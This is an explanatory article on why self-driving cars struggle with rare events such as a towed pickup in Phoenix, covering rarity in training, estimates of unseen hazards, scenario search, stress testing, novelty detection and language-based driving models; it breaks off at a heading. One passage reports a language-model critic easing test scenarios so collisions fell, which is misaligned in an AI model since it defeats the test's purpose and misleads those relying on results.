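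The rules probably did better because an instruction to keep clear of obstacles applies to any arrangement of cones, while the learned planners were trained on few such arrangements. But none of the five performed well, and all tended to miss the lane changes that the temporary layouts required. The results show that a model can learn ordinary driving without learning much about roadworks. However, these were research planners, trained on far less data than a robotaxi company has, so we can't infer from their scores how well Waymo's software generalises.

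A repair can also fail in the situation that prompted it. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training makes such behavior harder to correct, but calls this speculation.

### The curse of rarity

Repairing a learned model usually means giving it more examples, but rare events supply few. Liu and Feng call this difficulty the "curse of rarity". They argue that it doesn't depend on the exact shape of the tail. Even if there were only a few kinds of dangerous event, a model would struggle to learn them from ordinary driving, because they are rare and can occur in many different surroundings.

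Training adjusts a network in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates how each of the network's internal numbers should change to improve the result. It averages these changes, called the gradient, over the batch. If one example in a million contains a dangerous event and a batch has 1,000 examples, about 999 out of 1,000 batches contain no dangerous event. In the remaining batch, the example with the dangerous event is averaged with 999 others.

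Liu and Feng analyse the case in which ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Within any one batch, these examples still push the gradient in random directions, and this noise hides the signal from the rare example. Liu and Feng show that if p is the share of rare events, the variance of the gradient, a measure of this noise, is at least 1/p times what it would be using only the rare events. Variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so with p at one in a million, ordinary training needs about a million times as many examples to estimate the gradient equally well.

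The proof assumes that how much an example changes the network during training doesn't depend on whether the example is dangerous. This assumption is most plausible early in training, when the network's numbers are still close to random. Later, a network that already handles ordinary driving should learn little from another uneventful mile and more from a mistake, so the factor of a million is best read as an illustration.

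The imbalance between common and rare examples is nonetheless severe. According to Liu and Feng, common methods of compensating for scarce examples work when the most common class of object is up to about 1,000 times as frequent as the rarest, but in safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million. The imbalance also grows as a car becomes safer, because there are fewer dangerous events to learn from. One remedy is to train only on the rare events, but engineers must first find them and decide which ones qualify.

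### Estimating how much remains unseen

A company that keeps careful records can estimate how many of its future surprises will be new, even if it has no idea how many kinds exist. The method, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next surprise is new ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of surprises so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen only once.

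Suppose a fleet has recorded 20 surprises: five flooded lanes, four horse riders, three loose mattresses, two badly towed vehicles and six others, each of a different kind. Six kinds have appeared only once (N₁ = 6), so the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 6/20, or 30 per cent. If surprises come once every million miles, a new kind should appear about once every 3.3 million miles.

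This works because each of the 20 recorded surprises can be compared with the other 19, much as the next surprise will be compared with all 20. Six of them were the only one of their kind, so 30 per cent would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is therefore also about 30 per cent.

The estimate also gives the right answer for the 1,000 kinds of hazard. After 200 million miles, the fleet should have had 200 surprises, and about 164 kinds should have appeared exactly once. Dividing 164 by 200 gives 82 per cent, the share of surprises that will remain after the company repairs every kind it has met, and the calculation doesn't use the total number of kinds. In Koopman's two cases, the ratio after the same distance would be about 14 per cent with 100 kinds and almost 100 per cent with 100,000, so a company could tell the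 two cases apart long before it drove a billion miles.

The estimate, like the apparent rarity of a single failure, depends on how narrowly engineers describe each kind. It is always 100 per cent if every surprise counts as its own kind, and soon falls to zero if all surprises share one category. A practical rule is to count two surprises as the same kind only if the same repair would fix both.

The surprises must also be independent, so the two Phoenix collisions should count as one. Counting both would make the unseen part look smaller. With a sample of only 20 surprises, the estimate could easily be off by 10 percentage points or more. The method also leaves out surprises the company failed to notice, and it gives a harmless surprise the same weight as a deadly one.

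### Why old miles lose their value

All of these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles includes 92.1 million in Phoenix but only 8.6 million in Atlanta. If a local habit or road layout in Atlanta produces a hazard once every 10 million miles, there is a 42 per cent chance that Waymo's cars hadn't met it there by June 2026. For an equally common local hazard in Phoenix, the chance would be about one in 10,000. Waymo plans to open in Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, according to El Español, and it will begin in both without local driverless miles. Miles driven elsewhere still help with hazards that cities share, such as a child running into the road.

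New kinds of road have a similar effect. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using benchmarks that exclude freeways, where cars meet different closures at higher speeds. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three had entered a construction zone and another had tried to get round police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets. It later reported eleven closed-lane incidents in under six weeks, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

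A software release can add a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed. The fault behind Cruise's collision with the bus came from a release only ten weeks old, so the miles driven before that release were no evidence against it. Suppose a company replaces its software every quarter and drives 50 million miles with each version. If one version has no fatal crashes, the company can conclude from those miles alone, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the version's death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles. That limit is more than five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

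Miles driven before a software update should still count as evidence, because most of the software usually stays the same, but they should not count in full. How much they should count depends on what changed and whether the change could affect the hazard in question. A new voice for announcing stops should barely reduce their weight, while a retrained prediction model could change the car's response to almost anything.

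Miles driven are the wrong measure of exposure to events that affect a whole city at once. A fleet ten times as large wouldn't have encountered San Francisco's power cut any sooner. If a city has such an event once in ten years on average, a company that has operated there for three years has a 74 per cent chance of never having experienced one, however many cars it runs.

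## Searching for edge cases before they happen on the road

It is easy to write a test for a pickup towed backwards at an angle now that two Waymo cars have hit one. In November 2023, before the crashes, a team would have had to think of that test unprompted. A team trying to anticipate such cases would probably start by discussing what could go wrong, then search its driving logs, rebuild real scenes in simulation, and finally use software to search for crashes or generate new scenes.

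### Asking what could go wrong

The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part of a car works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that the standard sorts situations into four areas, by whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. The areas are shown here with examples from this history, on the assumption that nobody at Waymo had thought of the towed pickup.

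| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car ahead brakes normally | Area 2: the towed pickup, between the collisions and the repair |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd scene that the car happens to handle | Area 3: the towed pickup, before the collisions |

The standard requires developers to identify triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness. In Phoenix, the triggering condition was a vehicle whose body stayed at an angle to its direction of travel. Identifying a condition moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a working repair moves it to area 1. Developers must also test for situations that remain unknown.

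A team can explore area 3 without a car or a computer by using guide words, a method from the chemical industry. The team writes down what it expects to happen, applies a fixed list of words to each statement, and asks what could cause each deviation. The table shows this for the statement "the vehicle ahead moves in the direction its body points, inside its lane".

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible causes |
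|---|---|---|
| No | It doesn't move | Breakdown, parking |
| Reverse | It moves backwards | A driver who missed a turning, a backwards tow |
| Part of | Only part of it is in the lane | A wide load, a swinging trailer |
| Other than | It moves in a direction its body doesn't point | Ice, a push from another vehicle, a tow with the wheels turned |

The last row describes the Phoenix situation very broadly. A test with any vehicle moving at an angle to the direction it faces might have exposed the fault, even if nobody had mentioned tow trucks. But someone first has to write down the assumption that vehicles travel in the direction they face, which may seem too obvious to state.

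A group using guide words also considers one deviation at a time. Ten statements and seven guide words give 70 deviations, which the group can discuss in a few days. Those deviations form 2,415 pairs, which are too many to discuss in that time. A group that started from an ordinary tow, with the pickup facing forwards and its wheels straight, would have needed to combine two deviations to arrive at the tow in Phoenix.

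System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how the commands that control a car could cause harm. The team lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, diagrams what controls what, and considers each command in turn. The software might fail to give a command, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time, or end it too early or too late. One entry would be "the planner does not brake although a vehicle blocks part of the lane". The team then asks why the planner might predict that the lane will clear, and what could make a forecast wrong many times in a row. These questions can lead the team to the Phoenix fault even if nobody thinks of towing, but the team learns very little if it stops at "prediction error".

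Both methods mainly require expert time. Hodge and colleagues point out that STPA can produce a very large number of scenarios, only a small portion of which are edge cases. These examples also don't show that a team would have found the fault in 2023, because it is easy to ask the right question when one already knows the answer.

### Mining the driving logs

A company's cars may already have recorded an edge case and driven past it safely. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's researchers searched its logs for rare scenes and published a collection of them. They wrote rules to find categories such as roadworks, cyclists, debris and vehicles cutting in. The rules used labels that software had attached to the logs, including each object's type, track and predicted path. The researchers also used Gemini, Google's language model, to search the logs for particular unusual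 objects.

In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent. People then reviewed that selection and kept 30 per cent of it, leaving about 2,070 miles, or roughly one in every 3,100 miles of the original logs.

Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles. The 0.03 per cent covers all kinds of rare scene together, so each kind is rarer still. A kind that occurs once in 10 million miles had only a 47 per cent chance of appearing in these logs at all.

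The 30 per cent pass rate measures how many of the filter's choices were good, but not how many rare scenes it missed in the other 6.38 million miles. A team could estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of rejected miles. Even if it checked 3,000 miles and found no rare scenes, it could only conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 rejected miles contained one. The filter could still have missed over 6,000 such miles, three times as many as the reviewers kept.

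Waymo's criteria for special vehicles mention emergency vehicles but not tow trucks. The towed pickup might still have matched another criterion, for vehicles in the next lane that come dangerously close. A filter that compares old forecasts with what happened next would have had a better chance of finding it. Such a filter would flag a pickup that repeatedly failed to move left as predicted, even if nobody had thought of towing. But it would also flag many tracking errors and drivers who changed their minds, and it could find the pickup only if a car had already met one like it.

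The published collection contains 4,021 clips. Xu and colleagues give its total length as about 12 hours, but at their stated 20 seconds per clip it would be about 22 hours. To check that the scenes were unusual, they had Gemini rate the rarity of scenes in this and other collections from front-camera images. The Waymo clips scored highest, but the scores are a language model's estimates and don't measure how often such scenes occur.

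### How human raters score the driving

A rare scene is useful as a test only if someone decides how a car should drive in it. For the collection, raters watch a clip and pick the moment when the car has to make a decision. A trained model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, software reduces these to a smaller set, usually fewer than 12, and the raters choose three to score. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or poor progress, and raters can deduct more when a path has several faults. At least one of the three paths has to be a good choice.

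To evaluate a driving system, Waymo's researchers compare the path it proposes with the three scored paths, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. The system earns a path's full score if it stays within set distances of that path. Beyond them, the score falls quickly:

score = s × 0.1^(m − 1), for m above 1,

where s is the raters' score and m is the system's distance from the path divided by the permitted distance. The researchers calculate this ratio separately for distance along the road and distance to the side, and use the larger one. At 11 metres per second or more, a system may be off by 4 metres along the road and 1 metre to the side after 3 seconds, and by 7.2 and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. At lower speeds the limits shrink, to half at walking pace. The best match of the three counts at each moment, and the final score is the average of the two moments, but never less than 4.

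For example, suppose a system matches a path worth 8 points at 3 seconds but is 2.7 metres to the side of it at 5 seconds, and neither of the other paths fits better. Then m is 1.5 at 5 seconds, so the two scores are 8 and 2.5, and their average is 5.3.

This method suits scenes where the car has to make a clear choice, such as swerving round a falling scooter. It would work badly for the towed pickup. Suppose a car is 10 metres behind the pickup and closing at 2 metres per second, and the path with 10 points brakes gently, at 0.4 metres per second squared. A path that doesn't brake would hit the pickup after 5 seconds, but it would be only 1.8 metres ahead of the braking path after 3 seconds and 5 metres ahead after 5 seconds. Both distances are within the limits at city speeds, so the path that ends in a collision would also get 10 points.

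Xu and colleagues found that a simple model's scores rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they added training on rare scenes, more cameras and several attempts. The best outside entry they describe reached 7.99. The scores compare proposed paths with recorded clips, so the system never has to deal with the consequences of its own path.

### Rebuilding real scenes from dashcam video

In closed-loop simulation, the software's actions affect what happens next. If the simulated car brakes late, it ends up closer to the vehicle ahead and must respond from there. A company can build such simulations from its own logs, but dashcam videos cover far more places and odd events than any fleet's logs. The earlier comparison of planners in work zones used scenes that Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt from such videos with their system, Dash2Sim.

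Size and distance are hard to judge from a single moving camera, so the system matches the video with Google Street View images whose positions are known. It then detects and tracks the objects in the video, places them in three dimensions, and adds a road map from OpenStreetMap. When Ghosh and colleagues tested the matching step on recordings with known camera positions, the typical error in the car's path was about 10 centimetres, although the whole path could be 3 to 9 metres out of place on the map. Without the Street View images, reconstruction failed for more than half the scenes.

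Dash2Sim produced 4,244 scenes from 4,375 videos. Just over half of the scenes (2,201) passed the replay check, which required the human driver's route to score highly. The drivers had completed their trips without incident, so a low score pointed to an error in the reconstruction or the map.

The check is easy to run, but it can remove the most useful scenes because the simulator deducts points for hard braking and near misses, even when the driver did the right thing. An accurate simulation of the Phoenix collision would have failed the check because it showed a crash. Extending the method to crash videos would therefore require a way to tell a real collision from a reconstruction error.

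Ghosh and colleagues measured what makes work zones hard for planners. Removing all the moving traffic changed the planners' scores only modestly, so the main difficulty was the layout of cones and barriers. A planner can also appear safe because it hardly moves. One learned planner collided in only 4 per cent of the scenes but made very little progress, while a more aggressive one collided in 52 per cent. It is unclear how well such results predict driving on real roads.

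The tests bypass perception, but that wouldn't matter much for the towed pickup, because a planner given the pickup's exact position could still wrongly predict a left turn. The simulated traffic could hide this fault, though. Simulated vehicles that react to the car under test follow the centre lines of the lanes, so the pickup would presumably straighten out. It would keep its angle only if the simulator replayed its recorded path.

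Engineers can rebuild a real scene of a vehicle being towed, recorded by a robotaxi or another driver's dashcam, and test what would have happened at a different speed or angle. Rebuilding scenes doesn't by itself produce new kinds of situations to test.

### A towing scenario with five parameters

To vary a scene systematically, engineers first describe it in words, then replace the words with parameters and ranges, and finally pick a value for each parameter to get one test. Hodge and colleagues call these functional, logical and concrete scenarios. For the pickup, the words might be "a tow truck pulls a pickup along a street ahead of the car", and a coarse grid of values might look like this:

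| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the pickup's body and the road | −40 to 40 degrees, in steps of 10 | 9 |
| Sideways offset of the tow hook from the truck's centre | −0.5 to 0.5 metres, in steps of 0.25 | 5 |
| Direction the pickup faces | Forwards or backwards | 2 |
| Speed of the tow truck | 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 metres per second | 5 |
| Position of the tow truck | In the car's lane, in the lane on either side, or on either line between them | 5 |

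Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 2,250 combinations. If each test lasts 20 seconds and the simulator runs at normal speed, one computer needs 12.5 hours to run them all. Making the four numerical parameters ten times finer multiplies the number of tests by about 10,000, and the same computer would need about 14 years.

Of the 2,250 combinations, 1,000 are impossible because a pickup towed facing forwards rolls on its rear wheels. Those wheels don't steer, so the pickup can't stay at any angle other than zero unless they are locked and sliding. A team that ran these combinations anyway might waste time fixing crashes that could never happen, or make the car needlessly cautious.

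The remaining 1,250 combinations include the Phoenix collision. Suppose the car always drives 2 metres per second faster than the tow truck and uses the simple forecast from the worked example, which assumes that vehicles move the way they point. By a rough calculation, a little under 100 of the combinations, about one in 13, end in a collision. If the team picked 50 combinations at random, it would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one collision.

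So the search is easy once the tow angle is one of the parameters. Without it, the grid shrinks to 250 combinations, all with the pickup in line with the truck, and the car passes every test. The team could truthfully report 100 per cent coverage of its towing scenario, because it can measure coverage only against the parameters it listed.

Even if a team includes the pickup's angle, the pickup might not stay at that angle in the simulator. If the simulator models the pickup's wheels but always keeps them straight, the pickup swings into line whatever its starting angle. The team would also have to add the angle of the wheels, so someone has to know why a towed vehicle can stay crooked. That idea has to come from outside the search, perhaps from a guide-word session or a log filter that flagged repeated wrong forecasts.

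### Adaptive stress testing

In the towing example, one test in 13 fails. When failures are much rarer, random tests waste most of their time on uneventful driving. Adaptive stress testing uses the result of each simulation to choose what to try next. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A program makes small changes to the surroundings at each moment, and reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, trains it to cause a collision through the most likely sequence of changes. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the individual changes, the program looks for the crash with the largest product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ …

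In their experiment, a neural network found crashes that were more likely to happen than those found by an older search method, and it needed fewer simulator runs. But it needed a new search for every starting situation, so the 1,250 possible tows would have required 1,250 searches. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) changed the network so that it could use what similar starting situations have in common. The new network solved versions of the crosswalk problem that could not be solved before.

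The search can vary only what engineers choose to include. In one crosswalk test, *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) varied the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the pedestrian's measured position and speed. This simple model of sensor error did not include changes in labels, so the search could not have produced what happened in Tempe, where Uber's software changed a woman's label from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle".

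The results also depend on the probabilities that engineers assign. Suppose a team assumes that tow angles follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. An angle of 20 degrees then has about 1/3,000 the probability density of a straight tow, so the search will favor more probable crashes and miss the case the team needed to find, a towed pickup that stays at a large angle because its wheels are turned.

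Some crashes that a search finds are unavoidable. In one version of the crosswalk test, where the car starts 35 metres away at 11.7 metres per second, the search had the pedestrian speed up, step into the street and hit the car just as it passed. A search that controls the tow truck could swing the pickup into the side of a robotaxi that had no time to react. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the original method tends to find unavoidable crashes and to keep finding the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures. A team can also replay each crash with an ideal driver in place of the software and discard any that this driver couldn't prevent.

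### Training other drivers to be dangerous

Liu and Feng, who coined the term "curse of rarity", had already worked on a method to address it. In 2023 Feng and colleagues published dense reinforcement learning, a method that trains the simulated drivers around the test car to create dangerous situations. The researchers removed the long uneventful stretches from the training data and kept the moments that demand a response, such as another driver running a red light.

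Testing self-driving cars against simulated terrible drivers can reduce test miles by 99.99 per cent, according to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). That is a factor of 10,000, although the university's headline gives a factor of 1,000 for time and cost. At the larger factor, the 275 million miles needed to show that a car is no more deadly than human drivers would fall to 27,500.

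Such a large saving is possible because researchers make dangerous events more frequent in the test than on the road, then correct for the difference. If drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters on the road but once in 10 in the test, each resulting test crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is accurate only if researchers know how often drivers cut in dangerously on the road.

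The team tested real cars among virtual traffic on an urban and a highway test track, so the speed-up was measured with physical vehicles and not only in simulation. Because a real camera can't see a virtual car, the software under test presumably received the positions of the other vehicles directly. If so, the experiment didn't test perception.

Dense reinforcement learning speeds up estimates of how often a car crashes because of known kinds of dangerous driving. Its virtual drivers learn from ordinary traffic, so they can brake suddenly or cut in, but they can't reproduce a pickup being towed. A 99.99 per cent reduction in testing would be misleading for such a case, since the test could run forever without producing it.

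### Scenes generated by AI

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) presented in February, generates the camera images and lidar data a car would receive in an imagined scene. It is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo's engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that includes lidar data.

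Because the model produces raw sensor data, it can test perception as well as planning, unlike a simulator that gives the software a list of objects. Waymo shows scenes with a tornado, an elephant, a lion, and a car with furniture balanced on its roof. The scene most similar to the Phoenix case has a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

These are demonstrations, and Waymo didn't publish figures on how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar, how many faults the model has revealed, or how often those faults also appear on the road. The gap between simulated and real images can be large. When Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTron-Sim*, added simulated hard cases to the training data of an older planner, its error in difficult real scenes fell by only about 1 per cent. A language-model planner that they had adapted to both kinds of image improved by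 48 per cent. They studied training rather than testing, and used a conventional simulator, but a planner that learns little from simulated images may also behave differently in them, so its failures and successes in simulation may not carry over to the road.

An engineer could use the Waymo World Model to simulate a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards with its wheels turned. The scene might look realistic even if the pickup moves incorrectly. The model has learned from videos in which almost every vehicle goes where it points, so it might gradually straighten the pickup or make it turn left. The car would then pass the test because the simulator had made the same mistake as the planner. The engineer can check for this by measuring the pickup's angle and path in the generated lidar.

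### Scenarios written by language models

Someone still has to specify unusual scenarios, such as a vehicle under tow, and a language model might do so. Hodge and colleagues built a system that runs on a laptop, in which one language model writes scenarios, a second criticises them, and a simulator runs them. If the tested machine does badly, the first model writes similar scenarios; otherwise it writes different ones.

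The researchers tested a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting fixed obstacles. They compared 512 scenarios written by a language model with 512 random ones, and the robot attempted each scenario 50 times. It succeeded less often and collided more often in the language model's scenarios.

This measured advantage may come from the number of obstacles and tiles rather than from cleverer scenarios. The language model usually used the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random scenarios often had fewer of both. A fairer comparison would give the random method 10 obstacles and 20 tiles every time. The language model also covered less of the room and tended to produce neat patterns such as circles and blocking lines. Its critic could work against the purpose of the test. In one case, the revised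 scenario had fewer obstacles near the start "to ensure a clear initial corridor", and collisions fell from 144 to 89, although the robot ran out of time more often.

Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage, and an experiment with a robot among fixed obstacles reveals little about traffic. Language models are trained on text about tow trucks, steering locks and badly loaded vehicles, so one could plausibly suggest a pickup towed backwards with its wheels turned. Asking a current model would not test this, because its training data probably includes reports of Waymo's recall. A fair test would use a model trained before December 2023, describe only the streets and traffic of Phoenix, and count how many suggestions the model makes before it suggests the towed pickup.

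## Designing a system that copes with what it has not seen

Self-driving cars will meet situations that no test covered, however long a company searches for edge cases. Engineers can make a car notice that a scene is unfamiliar and drive more cautiously. They can add a simple check that stops it from hitting any solid object, whatever it is. Or they can train it so broadly that it works out a sensible response. The towed pickup in Phoenix is a hard test for all three approaches, because the cars evidently detected it but predicted its path wrongly.

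### Scoring how unfamiliar a scene is

An out-of-distribution detector scores each new image and compares the score with a threshold. Schmidt and colleagues built separate detectors for unfamiliar objects and for changes to the whole image, such as fog.

One method finds unfamiliar objects with a network that labels every pixel and estimates how uncertain each label is. A cluster of uncertain pixels suggests an object the network can't identify. Another method detects a change in the whole image. It takes the list of numbers the network computes from the image and measures how far it is from the lists for the training images. If the 50th nearest list is far away, the new image is probably unfamiliar.

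Researchers trained a network on Cityscapes street images and tested whether it could distinguish these familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They measured the share of one group, familiar or unfamiliar, that the network misclassified when it classified 95 per cent of the other group correctly. This error rate was below 1 per cent for street scenes from India and for images of real bad weather, about 5 per cent for Cityscapes images with added rain, and over 60 per cent for those with added fog.

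The best results may overstate how well the method works, because the Indian and bad-weather images came from different cameras and the detector may partly have recognised the camera. A robotaxi's cameras stay the same when it meets something new. The poor result for fog is less worrying than it seems, because the detector mostly missed light fog, which hardly affected the network's labels. As the fog thickened, its error rate fell from 84 to 7 per cent.

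Engineers can also train several prediction networks, say five, from different random starting points and compare their forecasts. The forecasts tend to be similar in situations like those in the training data, because all five networks were trained to match that data, and to differ elsewhere. A wide spread is therefore a warning. This method takes more computing, and it fails when the networks all make the same mistake. If almost every vehicle in the training data moved in the direction it faced, all five might forecast that the towed pickup would turn left, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the forecast was reliable.

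An image-based detector would probably have missed the pickup too, since each image showed ordinary vehicles. Comparing the car's forecasts with what happened next would have given a better warning. In the worked example of the Phoenix collision, the software predicted that the pickup would move 3.4 metres to the left within a second, but the pickup didn't move left at all. That mismatch would have been clear four seconds before contact. Like the log filter that makes the same comparison after a drive, this warning would produce false alarms.

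### False alarms per hour

Suppose a detector scores ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. Scores for familiar images follow a bell curve centered on 0, and scores for unfamiliar images follow one centered on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The car flags an image whenever its score exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar images missed | Familiar images flagged per hour |
|---|---|---|
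| 2 | 16% | 819 |
| 3 | 50% | 49 |
| 4 | 84% | 1 |

Successive images look much alike, so false flags come in runs. If a typical run lasts ten images, the middle threshold gives about five false alarms an hour. If real surprises happen once every million miles and the car averages 25 mph, it would have roughly 200,000 false alarms for every real surprise.

The right threshold depends on what the car does after a warning. If it asks remote assistance for help, a fleet of 800 cars would send about 65 needless requests a minute, and the ten agents in the earlier power-cut example could answer only 20 a minute. If it just leaves a bigger gap to the vehicle ahead for a few seconds, five false alarms an hour are tolerable. That response would have been enough in Phoenix, where the car needed to slow by only 2 metres per second.

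### A collision check that needs no labels

A car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. An independent collision check groups the lidar and radar readings that belong to the same solid object, measures how the object has moved over the last few readings, and projects that motion forwards. If the projection overlaps the path chosen by the main software, the check applies the brakes or rejects the path.

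Several developers have described systems of this kind. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has one that runs in parallel with the main driving software. According to a job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, it combines geometric methods and deep learning to process raw sensor data. Zoox's patent application *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022) covers a secondary system that validates the primary one and can take control of the car. The chipmaker NVIDIA has Safety Force Field, which can veto and correct the main system's commands.

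Ng, who introduced Safety Force Field for NVIDIA, calls it provably safe if all road users follow its rules and if perception and vehicle control stay within their design margins. A drunk driver breaks the first condition, and a chain too thin for the lidar to detect breaks the second.

In Phoenix, the check would have projected the pickup's true path, but whether it would have acted in time depends on when it was set to brake. The car in the worked example was closing at 2 metres per second. If the check braked at the last moment when hard braking, at 4 metres per second squared, could prevent a collision, it would act at a gap of half a metre. The car would close that gap in a quarter of a second, about as long as the brakes take to respond. If the check acted two seconds before contact, the gap would be 4 metres and gentle braking would be enough.

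Acting two seconds before a projected collision can cause needless braking in other situations. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 12 metres per second is 14 metres behind a car that has slowed to 5 metres per second to turn into a driveway. At those speeds they would collide in two seconds, but the car ahead will be out of the lane in one and a half. A human driver would ease off slightly. The check projects the car's measured motion, which is still mostly along the lane, and brakes. A prediction model avoids this mistake by treating the angle of the car's body as a sign that it is leaving the lane, but body angle was misleading in Phoenix. A check that ignores body angle cannot be set to handle the Phoenix case without some needless braking in cases like this one.

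Small measurement errors add to the problem. With the lane and vehicle sizes assumed earlier, and the robotaxi in the middle of its lane, its body and the pickup's would have overlapped by only about 0.3 metres. An error of 0.15 metres per second in the pickup's sideways speed, projected over two seconds, is enough to hide that overlap. The same error in the other direction would make the car brake for a vehicle that was going to pass 0.3 metres away. Because the check doesn't use object labels, it may also make the car brake for a plastic bag or a cloud of steam.

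Needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, so engineers have a good reason to make the system less ready to brake. Uber did this in Tempe by delaying hard braking for one second. The best public evidence for a separate check also comes from Tempe, where Volvo's own emergency braking usually avoided the pedestrian in simulations with ideal sensors. Patents and job advertisements don't show how often such checks prevent crashes or brake unnecessarily.

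### How a model turns words into a path

A novelty detector and a collision check can make a car slow down, but neither can interpret a police officer's hand signals. Vision-language-action models are meant to fill this gap. Engineers start with a model trained on huge amounts of text and images, from which it has learned facts about tow trucks, floods and police officers that may not appear in any driving log. They then train it to output a path.

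NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model. An encoder converts recent images from several cameras into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model then writes a short explanation, for instance that the car should move left because cones block the right side of the lane. A smaller network, the decoder, takes in the images and this text. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of values, which give the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path for each tenth of a second. Simple equations of motion convert these values into positions on the road.

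Earlier collections of driving explanations were often vague ("be cautious") or cited events that happened after the decision they were meant to explain. To avoid this, NVIDIA's labellers tied each explanation to one decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and used only causes visible before the decision. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, NVIDIA rewarded the model for explanations that another AI model graded as sound, and for paths that matched the explanation, were smooth, avoided collisions and stayed close to what a human expert drove.

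NVIDIA claims that the model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. In simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. In a real car, it responded within 99 milliseconds, the time in which a car moving at 13 metres per second travels 1.3 metres. A larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, became available for download in August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis* explains that it is meant to be used as a teacher model for training smaller models that run in the car.

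Waymo gives its language model a smaller role because it considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space. Waymo, too, trains large teacher models and transfers their skills to smaller ones. It claims that the language model helps with scenes far outside the usual training data, but offers only examples as evidence, such as the burning vehicle.

### Does reasoning improve the driving?

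Two datasets from 2026 test this. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the robotaxi developer Motional. The dataset contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from Motional's cars in several American cities. A language model rated the difficulty of candidate clips, and people confirmed about 82 per cent of those it selected. A clip qualified only if something unusual changed how the car drove. The annotations cover where things are, why the car acted as it did, and how risky other actions would have been.

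Huang and colleagues trained versions of one model on the same clips, with and without the reasoning annotations. They scored each five-second path out of 100:

score = C × D × (0.3P + 0.2S + 0.5H).

C stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, D for staying on the drivable area, P for progress, S for smoothness and H for similarity to the recorded driver. The annotations raised the score from 65.0 to 73.1. Much of the gain came from driving more like the recorded driver, but the collision-avoidance component also rose, from 94.9 to 96.3.

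The model achieved this without writing out its reasoning while it drove. A version trained to write out its reasoning first scored no better (70.2, against 70.9 for the comparable version that did not) and took 1.7 seconds to produce each path instead of 0.2. At 13 metres per second, the car would travel 22 metres before it had a new path. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict between slow reasoning and fast control as unresolved.

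Language models were also much better at answering questions about a scene than at forecasting it. After training on the dataset, they correctly answered over 90 per cent of multiple-choice questions about positions and motion. But even the best model predicted an object's path over five seconds with an average error of less than a metre only 0.2 per cent of the time. Such a model might correctly describe a pickup under tow and still be wrong about where it will go.

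### Models that don't do what they say

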